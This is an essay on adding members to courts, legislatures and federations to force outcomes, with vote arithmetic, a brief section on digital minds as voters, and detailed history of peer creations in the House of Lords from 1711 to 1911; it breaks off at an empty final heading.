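# Creating new members of a deciding body to force an outcome: peers, justices, states and digital minds

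## How adding members can decide a vote

Packing means creating new seats or members in a deciding body and choosing the newcomers for the way they will probably vote. A faction that is short of votes can use it to win without changing anyone's mind. British ministers have packed, or threatened to pack, the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of Parliament, whose members are called peers. Governments on several continents have added judges to their highest courts. The United States Congress has admitted new states partly for the senators they would send. Philosophers have recently begun to ask what would happen if the new voters were minds that run on computers.

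### What counts as packing

In American debate, "court-packing" has usually meant raising the number of judges on a court. The Czech legal scholars Kosař and Šipulová, in *Comparative Court-Packing* (2022), define it more broadly as any irregular, actively driven change to the make-up of an existing court that produces a new majority or weakens the old one. A government can do this by expanding the court, by emptying it (cutting seats, or blocking appointments so that seats stay vacant), or by replacing sitting judges with friendlier ones. Expansion, which is "packing" in the narrower sense of creating seats, removes no one but dilutes each sitting judge's vote, which might become one of eleven instead of one of nine. It is also the method that has close parallels in legislatures and federations.

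Filling an ordinary vacancy is different from adding members, even when the result looks the same. A president who replaces a dead liberal judge with a conservative may overturn the majority at once. But Kosař and Šipulová exclude such appointments because the seat already existed, it fell empty by chance, and an older rule determined who would fill it. They also exclude expansions that take so many years that the politicians who ordered them are gone before they can benefit.

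Two of their criteria are less firm than they look. "Irregular" cannot just mean unlawful, because some of the expansions on their list were made by constitutional amendment, and they concede that the judgement depends on a country's law, political culture and history. They also judge a reform by its effect rather than its purpose, so one that creates a new majority as a side effect still counts. A definition based on choosing members for their expected votes is a test of purpose. Purpose is harder to prove, since a government that wants its own judges can always say that the court has too much work, and observers mostly have to infer the motive from the timing and the choice of members. The advantage of testing purpose is that it excludes a court that grew because its caseload did.

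Researchers who study elections mathematically treat adding voters as a separate operation from bribery. *Coalition Tactics* (Barr, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) uses "bribery" for changing the preferences of existing voters and "control" for adding or deleting voters. In its model of adding voters, a manipulator with a limited budget chooses from a pool of outsiders, each with a price and fixed preferences, until a favoured coalition reaches a target share of the vote.

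Barr and colleagues prove that a computer can work out whom to add in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows at a manageable rate as the electorate grows. For each camp that might need more votes, the method takes the cheapest available outsiders first. Some forms of bribery are much harder to plan. If the price depends on how far the briber moves each voter's ranking, and small parties must clear a threshold to win seats, the problem is NP-hard, which means that no one knows an efficient method that always works. Barr and colleagues study proportional elections, not courts, but their result fits political experience fairly well, because the calculation has seldom been the obstacle to packing.

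Packing also differs from inventing voters, in which one person votes under several names, or a party splits itself on paper into several parties to gain bargaining power, without adding anyone new. A packed member is a real person who holds the seat lawfully and has his or her own vote, so an auditor will find no false names on the roll. A prosecutor may find no bribes either, because a government can pick people who already agree with it. Sometimes the government wants more certainty and asks for a promise first. A newcomer who gives one is a pledged member.

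### The arithmetic

Suppose that f members favour a proposal and a members oppose it, and that someone adds k new supporters. The proposal wins a simple majority when f + k is greater than a, so:

k > a − f

If a bench of nine judges splits 4 to 5, the losing side is one vote behind and needs more than one new judge to win. One new judge voting with that side would only tie the vote at 5 to 5, while two would make it 6 to 5.

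Many decisions need more than a simple majority. Let n be the size of the body before anyone joins and s the share that the proposal must reach. The newcomers enlarge the total as well as the number in favour, so the condition is (f + k)/(n + k) ≥ s. Multiplying out and collecting the terms in k gives:

k ≥ (s·n − f)/(1 − s)

If the same bench needs a two-thirds vote, s·n is 6 and f is 4. Dividing the difference of 2 by one-third gives six new judges, for a vote of 10 out of 15. Persuading existing opponents would take only s·n − f of them, in this case two. Adding members therefore takes 1/(1 − s) times as many people as persuasion, which is about twice as many at a simple majority and three times as many at two-thirds. The table gives the smallest whole numbers for the bench of nine.

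| Share required | New supporters to add | Opponents to win over | Opponents to remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 2 (6 to 5) | 1 (5 to 4) | 2 (4 to 3) |
| Two-thirds | 6 (10 to 5) | 2 (6 to 3) | 3 (4 to 2) |
| Three-quarters | 11 (15 to 5) | 3 (7 to 2) | 4 (4 to 1) |
| Unanimity | impossible | 5 (9 to 0) | 5 (4 to 0) |

The last row follows from the formula because 1 − s is zero when the vote must be unanimous. One opponent can then block a decision, however many supporters join. A higher threshold means that packing requires more new members. Giving every existing member a veto would prevent packing entirely, but it would also block most other business.

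These figures hold only if the newcomers vote as expected, and some will not. If each does so with probability p and otherwise votes the other way, a newcomer improves the margin by 2p − 1 votes on average. At p = 0.75, that is half a vote. A faction that trails by 20 votes would need 21 wholly reliable newcomers to win, but with p = 0.75 it would need 40 just to tie on average. Pledged members appeal to factions in good part because their votes are more reliable.

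The numbers f and a also have to count only the people who take part. In a large chamber where many members stay at home, the gap between the two sides in the vote may differ greatly from the gap among all members. Large courts often hear cases in panels, and Kosař and Šipulová point out that a government may need a majority only in the panel that matters to it, for example the one that handles election disputes.

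Packing can be worth doing even if it falls short of a majority. Kosař and Šipulová imagine a government with four friendly judges out of 15 that enlarges the court to 18. If all three new judges are friendly, the government's share rises from 27% to 39%. It still loses a straight vote by 11 to 7, but it now has to win over only three opponents to get a majority, instead of four. Sometimes the threat of new members is enough, because opponents who expect to be outvoted may give way before any are added.

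### Who may add members, and what restrains them

A faction can use the formula only with the creating power, the legal authority to add members. The Crown holds this power for the House of Lords. The UK Parliament's *Life Peerages Act 1958* lets the monarch use letters patent, a formal document issued under royal authority, to make anyone a peer for life with the right to sit and vote. According to the House of Lords' *People and Membership* (2021), the monarch appoints members on the Prime Minister's advice, though an independent commission recommends some of the non-party members. The UK Parliament states that the chamber has no upper limit on its membership.

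The Constitution lets Congress set the number of judges on the United States Supreme Court, as the Federal Judicial Center's *The Supreme Court of the United States and the Federal Judiciary* explains, and the first statute, in 1789, provided for six. The president nominates the judges and the Senate confirms them, so a party that wants to pack the court normally needs the presidency and both houses of Congress. Congress also admits new states, each of which brings two senators and at least one member of the House of Representatives. Under the clause reprinted in the University of Chicago Press's *Article 4, Section 3, Clause 1*, Congress needs the consent of the state legislatures concerned to carve a new state out of an old one or merge existing states. The National Constitution Center finds almost no other guidance in the text on how Congress should use its power to admit states.

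Packing is harder to recognise in the House of Lords than on a court because the Lords has no fixed size. A life peerage ends when its holder dies and leaves no vacancy to fill, so every new life peer is an addition. Parties that want more members there routinely seek what the Institute for Government's *Joining and leaving the House of Lords* calls "top-up" appointments. The power to create life peers is in regular use, and the House of Lords Library's running count of life peerages includes a batch that the government announced on 22 July 2026. Whether a batch amounts to packing depends on its size relative to the gap in a particular vote and on why those people were chosen.

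British law permits almost any number of new peers, yet governments do not create large numbers of them whenever they lose a vote. Part of the reason is convention, a rule of political conduct that people treat as binding although no court enforces it. The appointment of peers itself depends on a convention. The section of the 1958 Act that creates the power names only the monarch, who by convention follows the Prime Minister's advice.

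The UK Supreme Court set out the difference between law and convention in 2017, in a judgment on how Britain could begin to leave the European Union. Under the Sewel Convention, the UK Parliament does not normally legislate on matters devolved to Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland without the consent of the legislature there. The court held that it could recognise the convention but could not rule on its scope or operation. Judges, it wrote, are "neither the parents nor the guardians of political conventions; they are merely observers". Parliament had by then put the Scottish version of the convention into a statute, using the words "will not normally". The court read those words as a description of political practice that did not make the convention legally enforceable.

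Quoting an earlier Canadian judgment, the court said that breaching a convention can have consequences, including political defeat and loss of office. But the act remains legally valid. The court cited a 1960s case about Southern Rhodesia. In that case, the Privy Council, then the final court of appeal for British territories overseas, called a convention "very important" but held that it did not legally limit what Parliament could enact.

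If a statute fixes the size of a court at nine, anyone who wants to add a tenth judge must first find the votes to change the statute. But where only a convention discourages adding members, whoever has the power to appoint them can do so immediately and face the voters afterwards. A convention is weakest when a government would accept almost any later punishment to win the vote.

### Digital minds

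A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer and has, or may have, interests that matter morally. Whether any exists today is open to dispute. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) hold that a sufficiently faithful emulation of a human brain would be conscious, and they think it "not obvious" whether present or near-term AI systems are conscious to some degree.

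A digital stakeholder is a digital mind whose interests or votes count in a collective decision. People could give weight to a mind's welfare without giving it a vote. Bostrom and Shulman accept this, arguing that two beings with the same moral status need not be treated the same in every respect. Their example is limits on the political power of illegally mass-produced copies. Digital stakeholders might one day help decide questions such as succession, the replacement of humanity by AI as the holder of power over the future.

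Digital minds could remove two practical limits on packing. A government that packs a court must find lawyers who already hold the views it wants, just as the manipulator in the model of Barr and colleagues must choose from a fixed pool. A maker of digital minds might produce voters in very large numbers and set their preferences in advance. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a society must either regulate their creation or modify the rule of one person, one vote. Checking for fraud would not solve the problem, since each of these minds could be as real as any other voter.

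## The twelve peers of 1711 and the attempt to cap the peerage

In the autumn of 1711 the British government had the votes in the House of Commons, but not in the House of Lords, to end the War of the Spanish Succession. Britain had been fighting for almost a decade, largely to stop the Bourbons, the ruling family of France, from also holding Spain and its American colonies. Robert Harley, earl of Oxford, was lord treasurer and Queen Anne's chief minister. His mostly Tory ministry was negotiating a peace that would probably leave a Bourbon on the Spanish throne, and the rival party, the Whigs, meant to block it.

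Modern life peerages did not exist until much later. A new peer's seat normally passed to his eldest son and stayed in the family until the male line died out.

### "No Peace without Spain"

On 7 December the Queen told Parliament that a time and place had been set for peace talks. The Lords would normally have replied with an address of thanks, but the earl of Nottingham, a Tory whom Oxford had left out of office, moved to add a clause advising her that no peace could be "safe or honourable" if Spain and the West Indies went to any branch of the House of Bourbon. The government lost on all three questions that British History Online's *House of Lords Journal Volume 19* records for that day: whether to vote on the clause at all, whether to add it, and whether to adopt the address with the clause in it.

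The clerks did not enter the vote counts in the Journal. Later histories usually give a majority of one on the first question and a vote of 62 to 54 on the clause, though other counts exist. The Journal lists 117 lords as present, which fits a vote of that size. On those figures the ministry lost by eight votes, so nine reliable new peers would have reversed the result.

In the Commons the same policy failed by 232 votes to 106, according to the History of Parliament's life of Nottingham, *FINCH, Daniel (1647-1730)*. The Whigs had won in the Lords partly because Nottingham helped them over the peace. In return, they let through a bill he had long wanted against "occasional conformity", the practice of Protestants outside the Church of England taking its communion now and then to qualify for public office. He brought few Tories with him, but the Lords was so closely divided that a few votes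 mattered a great deal.

On 8 December, eleven peers signed a protest, printed by British History Online, that called the clause an "Encroachment on the Royal Prerogative" because the power to make war and peace belonged to the Crown. The address was only advice to the Queen, but a ministry that could not control the Lords could expect further attacks on the negotiations and on itself.

Before Oxford turned to creating peers, he relied on the bishops, the peers who represented Scotland, and "pensioner" peers, poor lords whom the government paid for their votes, as Eagles recounts in *By God my Lord, if you can bear this*. The bishops and the Scottish peers proved unreliable, and he struggled to rally even the pensioners. By the end of December, creating peers was one of the few methods he had left.

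### The Lords shut out the Scottish dukes

Before the twelve peers were created, the Lords had closed another route into the chamber. The 1707 union of England and Scotland gave the roughly 150 Scottish peers only sixteen elected seats in the Lords. The Queen had since made one of these peers, the duke of Hamilton, a peer of Great Britain as well, as duke of Brandon. If the new title carried a seat, the Crown could add as many Scottish nobles as it liked to the sixteen. This alarmed the opposition, because English peers tended to regard the Scots as poor and dependent on the court.

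On 20 December the Lords resolved, by a vote usually given as 57 to 52, that no British title granted to someone who had been a peer of Scotland at the time of the union could entitle him to sit and vote. The Queen could still grant such titles.

Oxford signed a protest against it, and the text on British History Online makes a fairly strong legal case. The protesters found no plain words in the Act of Union that took this power from the Crown. They also had a precedent in the duke of Queensberry, a Scottish peer in the same position who had sat and voted in two Parliaments under his British title of duke of Dover. The House had treated his new seat as a reason to reject his vote in the election of the sixteen, which cost another Scottish peer his place. The majority also refused to ask for the judges' opinion, although the judges were in attendance.

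That refusal suggests that the majority feared the answer. In 1782 the Lords put the same question to the judges and then admitted a later duke of Hamilton as duke of Brandon. A chamber that decides who may join it has some defence against packing, but its majority can use the same power to exclude people with a good legal claim. In 1711 the peers who judged the claim stood to lose votes if it succeeded.

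### Who the twelve were

Fewer than 90 peers were listed as present when the Lords met on 22 December. Nottingham took advantage of the low attendance to carry another address about the peace talks, asking the Queen to have her negotiators work closely with the allies. The peers then adjourned until 2 January, according to the record on British History Online. The Commons were not due back until 14 January, and Eagles writes that the Whigs hoped to use the gap to get ahead of a Commons investigation into the duke of Marlborough, the commander whose campaigns they had supported.

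Oxford used the recess to have new peers created. Only the Queen could create them, and she agreed reluctantly. Between 28 December and 1 January she issued the documents that brought twelve men into the House of Lords.

| Title in the Lords | Man | Who he was |
|---|---|---|
| Lord Compton | James Compton | Heir to the earl of Northampton |
| Lord Bruce | Charles Bruce | Heir to the earl of Ailesbury |
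| Baron Hay | George Hay | Oxford's son-in-law, heir to a Scottish earldom |
| Baron Mountjoy | Thomas Windsor | Irish viscount, uncle of the earl of Plymouth |
| Baron Burton | Henry Paget | Heir to Lord Paget |
| Baron Mansel | Sir Thomas Mansel | Baronet and ally of Oxford |
| Baron Middleton | Sir Thomas Willoughby | Baronet |
| Baron Trevor | Sir Thomas Trevor | Chief Justice of the Common Pleas, ally of Oxford |
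| Lord Lansdowne | George Granville | Ally of Oxford |
| Baron Masham | Samuel Masham | Husband of the Queen's favourite |
| Baron Foley | Thomas Foley | Ally of Oxford |
| Baron Bathurst | Allen Bathurst | Member of a Tory dining club |

Only ten of the twelve peerages were new. Compton and Bruce entered the House early, each in a barony that belonged to his father. Paget received a new peerage but also stood to inherit a seat. Oxford was mostly giving these three men votes sooner than they would otherwise have had them. The other nine peerages added hereditary seats that would outlast the peace and the ministry.

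The resolution of 20 December also did not cover anyone on the list. Hay was heir to a Scottish earldom but had not himself been a peer of Scotland at the union. Windsor already held an Irish title, but the resolution did not mention Irish peers.

Masham was a late choice, and The History of Parliament says he probably got his place because Sir Michael Warton had turned down a peerage. Masham's wife, Abigail, served in the Queen's bedchamber, and the Queen worried that other peeresses would take offence if one of their rank did such menial work. She gave way on condition that Abigail kept her post. Masham, Hay, Granville and Bathurst belonged to the same Tory dining club, so Oxford had good reason to expect their votes without asking for a pledge.

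### The first vote and the objections

All twelve took their seats on 2 January 1712. The Queen then asked the House to adjourn until 14 January, when the Commons were due back. The peers debated the request and agreed to it, so the Whigs lost the chance to act before the Commons returned. The record on British History Online gives no vote count. Eagles credits the new peers with helping the ministry win its first significant victory.

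Nottingham objected that a message of this kind had no precedent, and that the House, which was also a court, already had cases listed for the days in between. The History of Parliament records that he persuaded five other peers to vote against adjourning. One of them, Lord Conway, had escorted three of the new peers into the chamber that day, and another, Lord Guernsey, had escorted Bruce. Evidently a peer could accept the new men and still oppose the ministry's plans for their votes.

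In the best-known complaint, the Whig earl of Wharton asked whether the twelve, the number of a jury, would speak one by one or through their foreman. He was mocking the idea that they would use their own judgement. Other critics asked whether the Crown could properly create so many peers at once for a minister's convenience. Anne had made about half a dozen together earlier in her reign, and coronations often brought a batch of new titles, but these twelve were created in the middle of a political crisis.

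Hardly anyone could call the men unfit. Most had the wealth and family connections then expected of a peer, and Masham, whom critics mocked most, was the poorest. So most of the twelve had something like a claim to a peerage even without a close vote pending. That could justify making any one of them a peer at some point, but it could hardly explain why all twelve had to arrive in the same week, three and a half weeks after a lost vote.

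The ministry did better in the Lords from then on, but the twelve new votes cannot explain all of the improvement. In June 1712 the House heavily defeated Nottingham's proposal that the allies should guarantee the peace. Twelve votes could only have changed a narrow result, so many existing peers must have sided with the ministry too. Some may have switched sides because they now expected it to win.

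### The charge against Oxford

After the Queen died in 1714, George I, who had opposed the peace, turned to the Whigs. The Commons impeached Oxford in 1715. Impeachment, in which the Commons prosecuted and the Lords judged, let Parliament punish a minister for advice the monarch had followed. In the message he carried to the Lords, printed by British History Online, Lord Coningsby referred to "traiterous Practices". Most of the charges concerned the peace, but in the sixteenth article the Commons accused Oxford of undermining the independence of the Lords by advising the Queen to create twelve peers.

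This article charged Oxford with high crimes and misdemeanours, a lesser category than treason. Because the Commons accepted that the Crown had the right to create peers, they had to argue that Oxford had committed a crime by recommending a lawful act for a bad purpose. The constitution set no limit on how many peers could be created at once, so the case rested entirely on his motive and the unusual size of the creation.

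Oxford's trial ended without anyone deciding whether the argument was sound. It opened in Westminster Hall on 24 June 1717 and continued, with adjournments, to 1 July, according to the title page of *The tryal of Robert Earl of Oxford and Earl Mortimer*, as catalogued by the Grub Street Project. The Lords decided to settle the treason charges before hearing the lesser ones. The Commons refused to proceed on those terms, and when no prosecutors appeared, the peers acquitted Oxford. A broadsheet of that year, *A full and true account of the whole proceedings of the tryal*, reported that he had been "fully acquitted late last night".

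He had spent about two years in the Tower of London by then, but the Commons had impeached him largely for his part in the peace, as Jones points out in *Harley, Robert, 1st earl of Oxford and Earl Mortimer*. A later minister could reasonably conclude from the case that losing power to his enemies was dangerous, but it remained unclear whether creating peers was dangerous in itself.

### The Peerage Bill of 1719

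A later Whig ministry tried to pass a law to prevent a repetition. In February 1719 the duke of Somerset proposed in the Lords that Parliament should limit the number of peers, and the two leading ministers, Lord Sunderland and Lord Stanhope, supported him. The king sent word that he would accept a limit on his power to create them.

The plan would have let the Crown add no more than six English peerages to the roughly 178 then in the House, for a maximum of about 184. After that, the king could create a new peerage only when an existing one died out, except for members of the royal family. Twenty-five hereditary Scottish peers would replace the sixteen elected ones.

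Supporters of the bill could point to 1711 as proof that the danger was real. They argued that the Lords could never act as an independent check on the Crown if a minister could produce twelve votes in a week. The essayist Joseph Addison defended the bill on such grounds in his paper *The Old Whig*. The argument was sound within limits, and the Whigs had been on the losing side in 1711.

Sunderland and Stanhope also had a more immediate motive. George I had quarrelled bitterly with his son, the Prince of Wales, who associated with the two ministers' opponents. Once he became king, the prince would probably dismiss the ministers, and he might create enough peers to break their majority in the Lords. A cap passed before his accession would preserve that majority after they lost office.

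The ministers would also have filled the fifteen extra places (six English peerages and nine Scottish seats) before the cap took effect, three more than Oxford had added. A cap fixes a chamber's balance on the day it takes effect, so whoever chooses that day and fills the last seats can gain much of what packing the chamber would have given them.

Stanhope withdrew the bill in April 1719 after it met opposition. The ministers brought it back in November, and the Lords passed it within days. Existing peers had good reason to support it, since it would make their titles rarer and their votes harder to dilute.

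Robert Walpole, a Whig then out of office who later became the dominant minister of the age, led the resistance in the Commons. He argued that the chance of a peerage encouraged public service. The ancient Romans, he said, had made the temple of virtue the only way into the temple of honour, whereas under the bill a man could reach honour only when some noble family died out. He also appealed to the many country gentlemen in the Commons who hoped that they or their descendants might become lords, and who would have to give up that hope if the bill passed. On 8 December 1719 the Commons rejected it by 269 votes to 177.

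Self-interest may have mattered as much as principle on both sides, with peers voting to protect the value of their seats and commoners voting to keep their chance of joining them. Oxford spoke against the bill in the Lords, saying that although he expected nothing more from the Crown, he would not help to remove so valuable a part of its power. Richard Steele, a Whig writer and member of Parliament, also opposed the bill, although he had once been Oxford's enemy. In a public letter to Oxford, he recalled attacking him in the days "when you could make twelve Peers in a Day".

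### The closed-body objection

Opponents of the bill also had a constitutional argument that applies well beyond Britain in 1719. If the king and the Commons disagreed, the king could dissolve the Commons and call an election, but no one could replace the Lords that way. If the king and the Commons both wanted a measure and the Lords refused it, the only lawful way to overrule them was to create new peers, and the bill would have removed that power.

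Suppose a capped House of 184 hereditary peers split 80 to 104 against a measure that everyone else supported. Without the cap, the Crown could create 25 new peers and win by one vote. Under the cap, it would have to wait for opponents' families to die out and give their seats to supporters. Each replacement would shift the margin by two, so the Crown would need thirteen. If two titles in the whole House lapsed each year, split evenly between the sides, opponents could block the measure for about thirteen years.

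Neither voters nor a court could have removed the majority. Parliament could in principle have repealed the cap, but only with the consent of the Lords, so the peers whose votes it protected would have had a veto over ending it. They would have passed both their seats and this veto to their sons.

There is still a case for a cap. If the power to create peers is unlimited, the Lords can resist a determined government only until the documents are ready, which took a few days in Oxford's case. The chamber may still delay or advise, but it cannot reliably stop anything a minister wants badly enough. If it is meant to check ministers, the power to add members can defeat that purpose.

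In 1719 Parliament had to choose between letting ministers keep the power to overwhelm the Lords and making the Lords impossible to overrule. How bad each danger is depends partly on what else limits the people involved. The power to create peers is less alarming if monarchs are reluctant to use it or if ministers expect to suffer for it later. The peerage grew only slowly for about sixty years after the bill failed, although no law limited its size. This supports Walpole's side, but only slightly, because ministers in those decades usually managed the Lords through offices, pensions and the appointment of bishops. They seldom needed to create votes when they could secure existing ones. Jones credits Oxford himself with building up a "party of the crown" in Parliament, which Walpole later refined.

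A cap is less dangerous in a chamber whose members face election or serve short terms, because a hostile majority will change without any new seats. It also matters less if the chamber can only delay a measure. The Lords of 1719 had hereditary seats and could reject bills outright, so they were close to the worst case for a cap.

The two sides debated whether to cap the peerage strictly or leave the Crown's power unlimited, but Parliament had options in between. It could have limited how many peers the Crond could create in one year, which would have prevented a sudden batch of twelve while still allowing the membership to change. Or it could have fixed the normal size of the House and allowed a few extra seats for a deadlock, as Canada later did for its Senate. Because the bill was defeated, the Crown's power to create peers still had no legal limit, and ministers threatened to use it on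 a much larger scale in 1832 and 1911.

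## The threats to flood the House of Lords in 1832 and 1911

### The Reform Bill

On 8 October 1831 the House of Lords rejected the Reform Bill by 41 votes, 199 to 158. The bill would have abolished the Commons seats of "rotten boroughs", places with very few voters, and given more people the vote. Earl Grey's Whig ministry had won a general election over it that spring, and the Commons had then passed it by 345 votes to 236, according to The Peel Web's *The Reform Act Crisis*. After the Lords rejected it, riots broke out in Derby and Nottingham, and later in Bristol. Grey introduced a new version of the bill in December.

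In January 1832 the cabinet asked King William IV to create new peers if the bill would otherwise fail, and he agreed. The Lords gave the bill its second reading, the vote on its general principle, by 184 to 175. But on 7 May they voted by 151 to 116 to postpone the clauses that abolished the rotten boroughs. Thirty-six new peers who supported the bill would have reversed that result. The cabinet asked for 50 to 60, the King refused despite his agreement in January, and the ministers resigned.

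The duke of Wellington, a Tory former prime minister, tried to form a government so that the King would not have to create peers. The King still insisted on extensive reform, so this government would have had to pass at least part of a bill that Wellington thought harmful. Wellington could not find enough support in the Commons and advised the King to recall Grey. On 18 May the King gave Grey full authority to create peers.

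Grey never used the King's agreement to create new peers. The King, who had agreed unwillingly, wrote to peers behind Grey's back to warn them what another rejection would bring, according to UK Parliament's *Reform and the Birmingham connection*. According to the Victorian Web, Wellington told Tory lords to support the bill or stay away, and over two hundred lords missed the vote. On 4 June the bill passed by 106 to 22. The opposing vote had been 151 four weeks earlier, and there is little sign that the absentees had come to like the bill any better. The earl of Harrowby told the House that he had lately kept out of its proceedings from "intense disgust", as Hansard's *Parliamentary Reform Bill for England* records.

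Wellington had argued in May that threatening to create peers was as bad as creating them. In a speech printed in Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, he said that if lords stayed away for fear of new peers, ministers would still have forced the House into a decision it did not want to make. He was right about the Reform Bill, but 50 or 60 new Whigs, and their heirs after them, would also have voted on every later bill. With only the threat, the Tories who stayed away in June kept their seats and could return in the same numbers for the next vote.

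Grey defended the power to create peers much as opponents of the 1719 cap had, by comparing it with the Crown's power to dissolve the Commons. Without it, he said, the country would be under an "uncontrollable oligarchy". The Peel Web objects that a dissolution passes the decision to the voters, while ministers who create peers are judges in their own cause. Grey could answer that the voters had already decided the matter in the 1831 election. But in a private letter of March 1832, which a Conservative read to the Commons in 1911, he called creating peers "a measure of extreme violence" and a dangerous precedent.

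### The budget of 1909 and Edward VII's condition

In 1909 the Conservatives had a large majority in the Lords. They were also called Unionists because they opposed Home Rule, a separate parliament for Ireland within the United Kingdom. After the Liberals won a huge majority in the Commons in 1906, the Lords blocked or rewrote several of their main bills. In November 1909 the Lords rejected that year's entire budget, which the chancellor, David Lloyd George, had designed partly to tax land.

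The Lords had a legal right to do this, but by long-standing convention they left taxation to the Commons. Herbert Asquith, the prime minister, compared their right with the monarch's right to veto a bill. In a speech reprinted in *PROCEEDINGS IN PARLIAMENT (1909-32)*, he said that the royal veto was still lawful, but that a minister who advised using it after two hundred years of disuse would deserve impeachment.

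Asquith called an election for January 1910. The Liberals lost many seats and could govern only with the support of Labour and the Irish Nationalists, so UK Parliament's *Constitutional crisis* calls the result inconclusive. The Lords accepted that the budget now had popular backing and passed it in April. By then the government wanted to end the Lords' veto altogether. Its Parliament Bill would stop the Lords from rejecting finance bills and let any other bill become law without their consent once the Commons had passed it in three successive sessions.

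The Lords were unlikely to agree to this unless the King was willing to create peers. Edward VII thought he would not be justified in doing so until after a second election, since the January one had been about the budget. Asquith accepted this condition, according to Spender and Asquith's *Life of Herbert Henry Asquith, Lord Oxford and Asquith* (1932), a sympathetic biography co-written by one of his sons. The condition caused him immediate trouble with supporters who had assumed he already had the King's promise. But it also addressed the objection that ministers were judging their own cause, because voters could dismiss them before any new peer took a seat.

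On 14 April Asquith told the Commons that he would not recommend another election except under conditions that would ensure that the voters' judgement became law. Three weeks later Edward VII died. Both parties wanted to spare his son, George V, a crisis at the start of his reign. Their leaders met privately from June to November but failed to find a compromise.

### The undertaking of November 1910

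On 15 November the cabinet sent George V a minute, which Asquith later read out in the debate printed in Hansard's *Creation of Peers*. Ministers said they could not advise an election without an understanding that, if the new House of Commons approved their policy by an adequate majority, the King would be ready to use his powers, including creating peers if necessary. They also proposed keeping his intentions secret until the occasion arose.

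George V told Asquith the next day that he had no alternative but to assent. The one change he obtained was that the government had to put the Parliament Bill before the Lords ahead of the election. When Asquith announced the dissolution on 18 November, a Liberal member asked about his April pledge. Asquith replied that it still stood but refused to discuss his advice to the King.

In December the Liberals and the Conservatives each won 272 seats. With Labour and the Irish, the government had a majority of 126. Conservatives pointed out that they had a majority of fourteen in England.

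Neither Arthur Balfour, the Conservative leader, nor Lord Lansdowne, who led the party in the Lords, knew what the King had agreed to, but both could see that their position was weak. Balfour wrote to Lansdowne on 27 December that he expected ministers to demand guarantees from the King, and that the King had no other government to turn to. Lansdowne told the King in January that the Lords might pass an amendment that changed the issue, which would make it awkward for ministers to ask for hundreds of new peers.

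In May Lansdowne introduced his own plan for a House of about 350 members, with no automatic seats for hereditary peers. The Crown could have added at most five new peers a year, a kind of limit that Parliament might have tried in 1719. Conferences, joint sittings and finally a referendum would have settled deadlocks between the two Houses. Spender and Asquith report contemporary talk that most peers, in a secret ballot, would have preferred the Parliament Bill to Lansdowne's plan, because it would take some of their power but leave them their seats. Lansdowne's bill went no further than its second reading.

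### July and August 1911

The Lords gave the Parliament Bill a second reading without a vote and then rewrote it. Their version required Home Rule and certain other constitutional measures to be put to the voters if the two Houses disagreed about them, which Asquith's Irish allies could not accept.

On 20 July Asquith told Balfour and Lansdowne that the King would create enough peers to pass the bill, according to the Journal of Liberal History's *On This Day*. When Asquith rose to speak in the Commons four days later, Conservatives shouted "traitor" and drowned him out for half an hour. He did not disclose the November undertaking until 7 August, when he did so with the King's permission in reply to a motion of censure from Balfour.

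By then the Conservatives had split. Lansdowne and Balfour wanted their peers to abstain, but the "diehards", led by Lord Halsbury, wanted to insist on the amendments. The diehards thought the Liberals were bluffing, according to UK Parliament's *The Conservatives split*.

Both groups hated the bill but disagreed about what the House would be worth afterwards. Lord Midleton, who supported abstention, reasoned that the bill would become law either way. If it passed without new peers, the Conservatives would keep their majority and could use the two years' delay it left them, above all against Home Rule. If the government flooded the House, they would lose the delay as well. The diehards placed little value on a two-year delay, and some argued that voters would never rally to a party that gave in to threats. One peer had asked Unionist clubs, mostly in Ireland, how they wanted him to vote,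 and all 121 that he counted told him to resist.

Lord Morley answered the charge of bluffing on 10 August. Speaking for the government, he read out a prepared statement that if the bill failed that night, the King would agree to create enough peers to defeat "any possible combination" of the opposition parties (Hansard 1911). He reread it at another peer's request and added that every vote against his motion was a vote for "a large and prompt creation of Peers".

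The bill passed that night by 131 votes to 114. Lexden, in *The bishops and the rats*, breaks down the majority into 81 Liberals, 37 Conservatives and 13 bishops. If those Conservatives had abstained as their leaders wished, the bill would have failed by 94 to 114. If the bishops alone had abstained, it would still have passed by four votes. In 1832 it had been enough for most opponents to stay away, but in 1911 there were so many determined diehards that the government also needed some opponents to vote for the bill.

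George V wrote in his diary that night that he was relieved to be spared "any further humiliation by a creation of peers" (quoted in Hardie, *The King and the Constitutional Crisis of 1911*).

### How many peers?

Accounts of 1911 give very different figures for the number of new peers, because they are counting different things.

| Figure | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| Over 200 | A loose description of the King's promise in the Journal of Liberal History |
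| 249 | The names on a list of Liberal supporters that Asquith compiled |
| 250 | The same list, rounded |
| 350 | A rumour of July 1911 about the length of the list |
| 300 to 400 | The size of the creation that Lord Crewe, the Liberal leader in the Lords, talked about |
| Over 400 | Roughly what it would take to outvote every opponent in a full House |

The count of 249 comes from Lexden's article. In a letter to a newspaper, Lexden put the threat at 400 peers and said that Asquith had drawn up the list of names, which seems to combine the list with the highest figure in circulation. The rumour of 350 reached New Zealand by cable, and the Taranaki Daily News' *PEERS TO ORDER* (1911) reported it, saying that the government would create fifty peers first.

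The King did not promise any particular number of new peers. Lansdowne said in the final debate that this was his understanding, and Morley did not correct him. If the 37 Conservatives and 13 bishops who voted with the government on 10 August had stayed away, it would have lost by 81 to 114, and 34 new peers would have been enough. But Morley had promised enough peers to overcome any possible combination of opponents. Midleton estimated that the House had 600 members and that the government could bring in 80 or 90 of them. If all the others had voted against the bill, the government would have needed about 420 to 440 new peers.

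The 249 new peers on Asquith's list would have given the government about 330 votes, nearly three times as many as the diehards got, but the government would still have lost if every peer had voted. Lexden mentions a plan to introduce the new members at six an hour, which would have taken more than 41 hours for the whole list.

Lexden calls the men on the list highly reputable, so unfitness was probably not a serious objection. Conservatives objected to the expected bargain. Balfour said the newcomers would receive seats in return for a pledge to destroy the body they were joining. F. E. Smith, another Conservative, said ministers might want such a pledge because wealthy Liberals had taken peerages for fifty years and then failed to support the party when it needed them. Neither man gave evidence that Asquith had asked anyone for a pledge.

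The Manawatu Herald's *BRITISH POLITICS* (1911) reported that some newspapers were discussing whether the Lords might refuse to seat men whom the Crown had ennobled for "corrupt purposes". The House had shut out the duke of Hamilton in 1711, but it never tested whether it could do the same to hundreds of peers at once.

### Was the threat legitimate?

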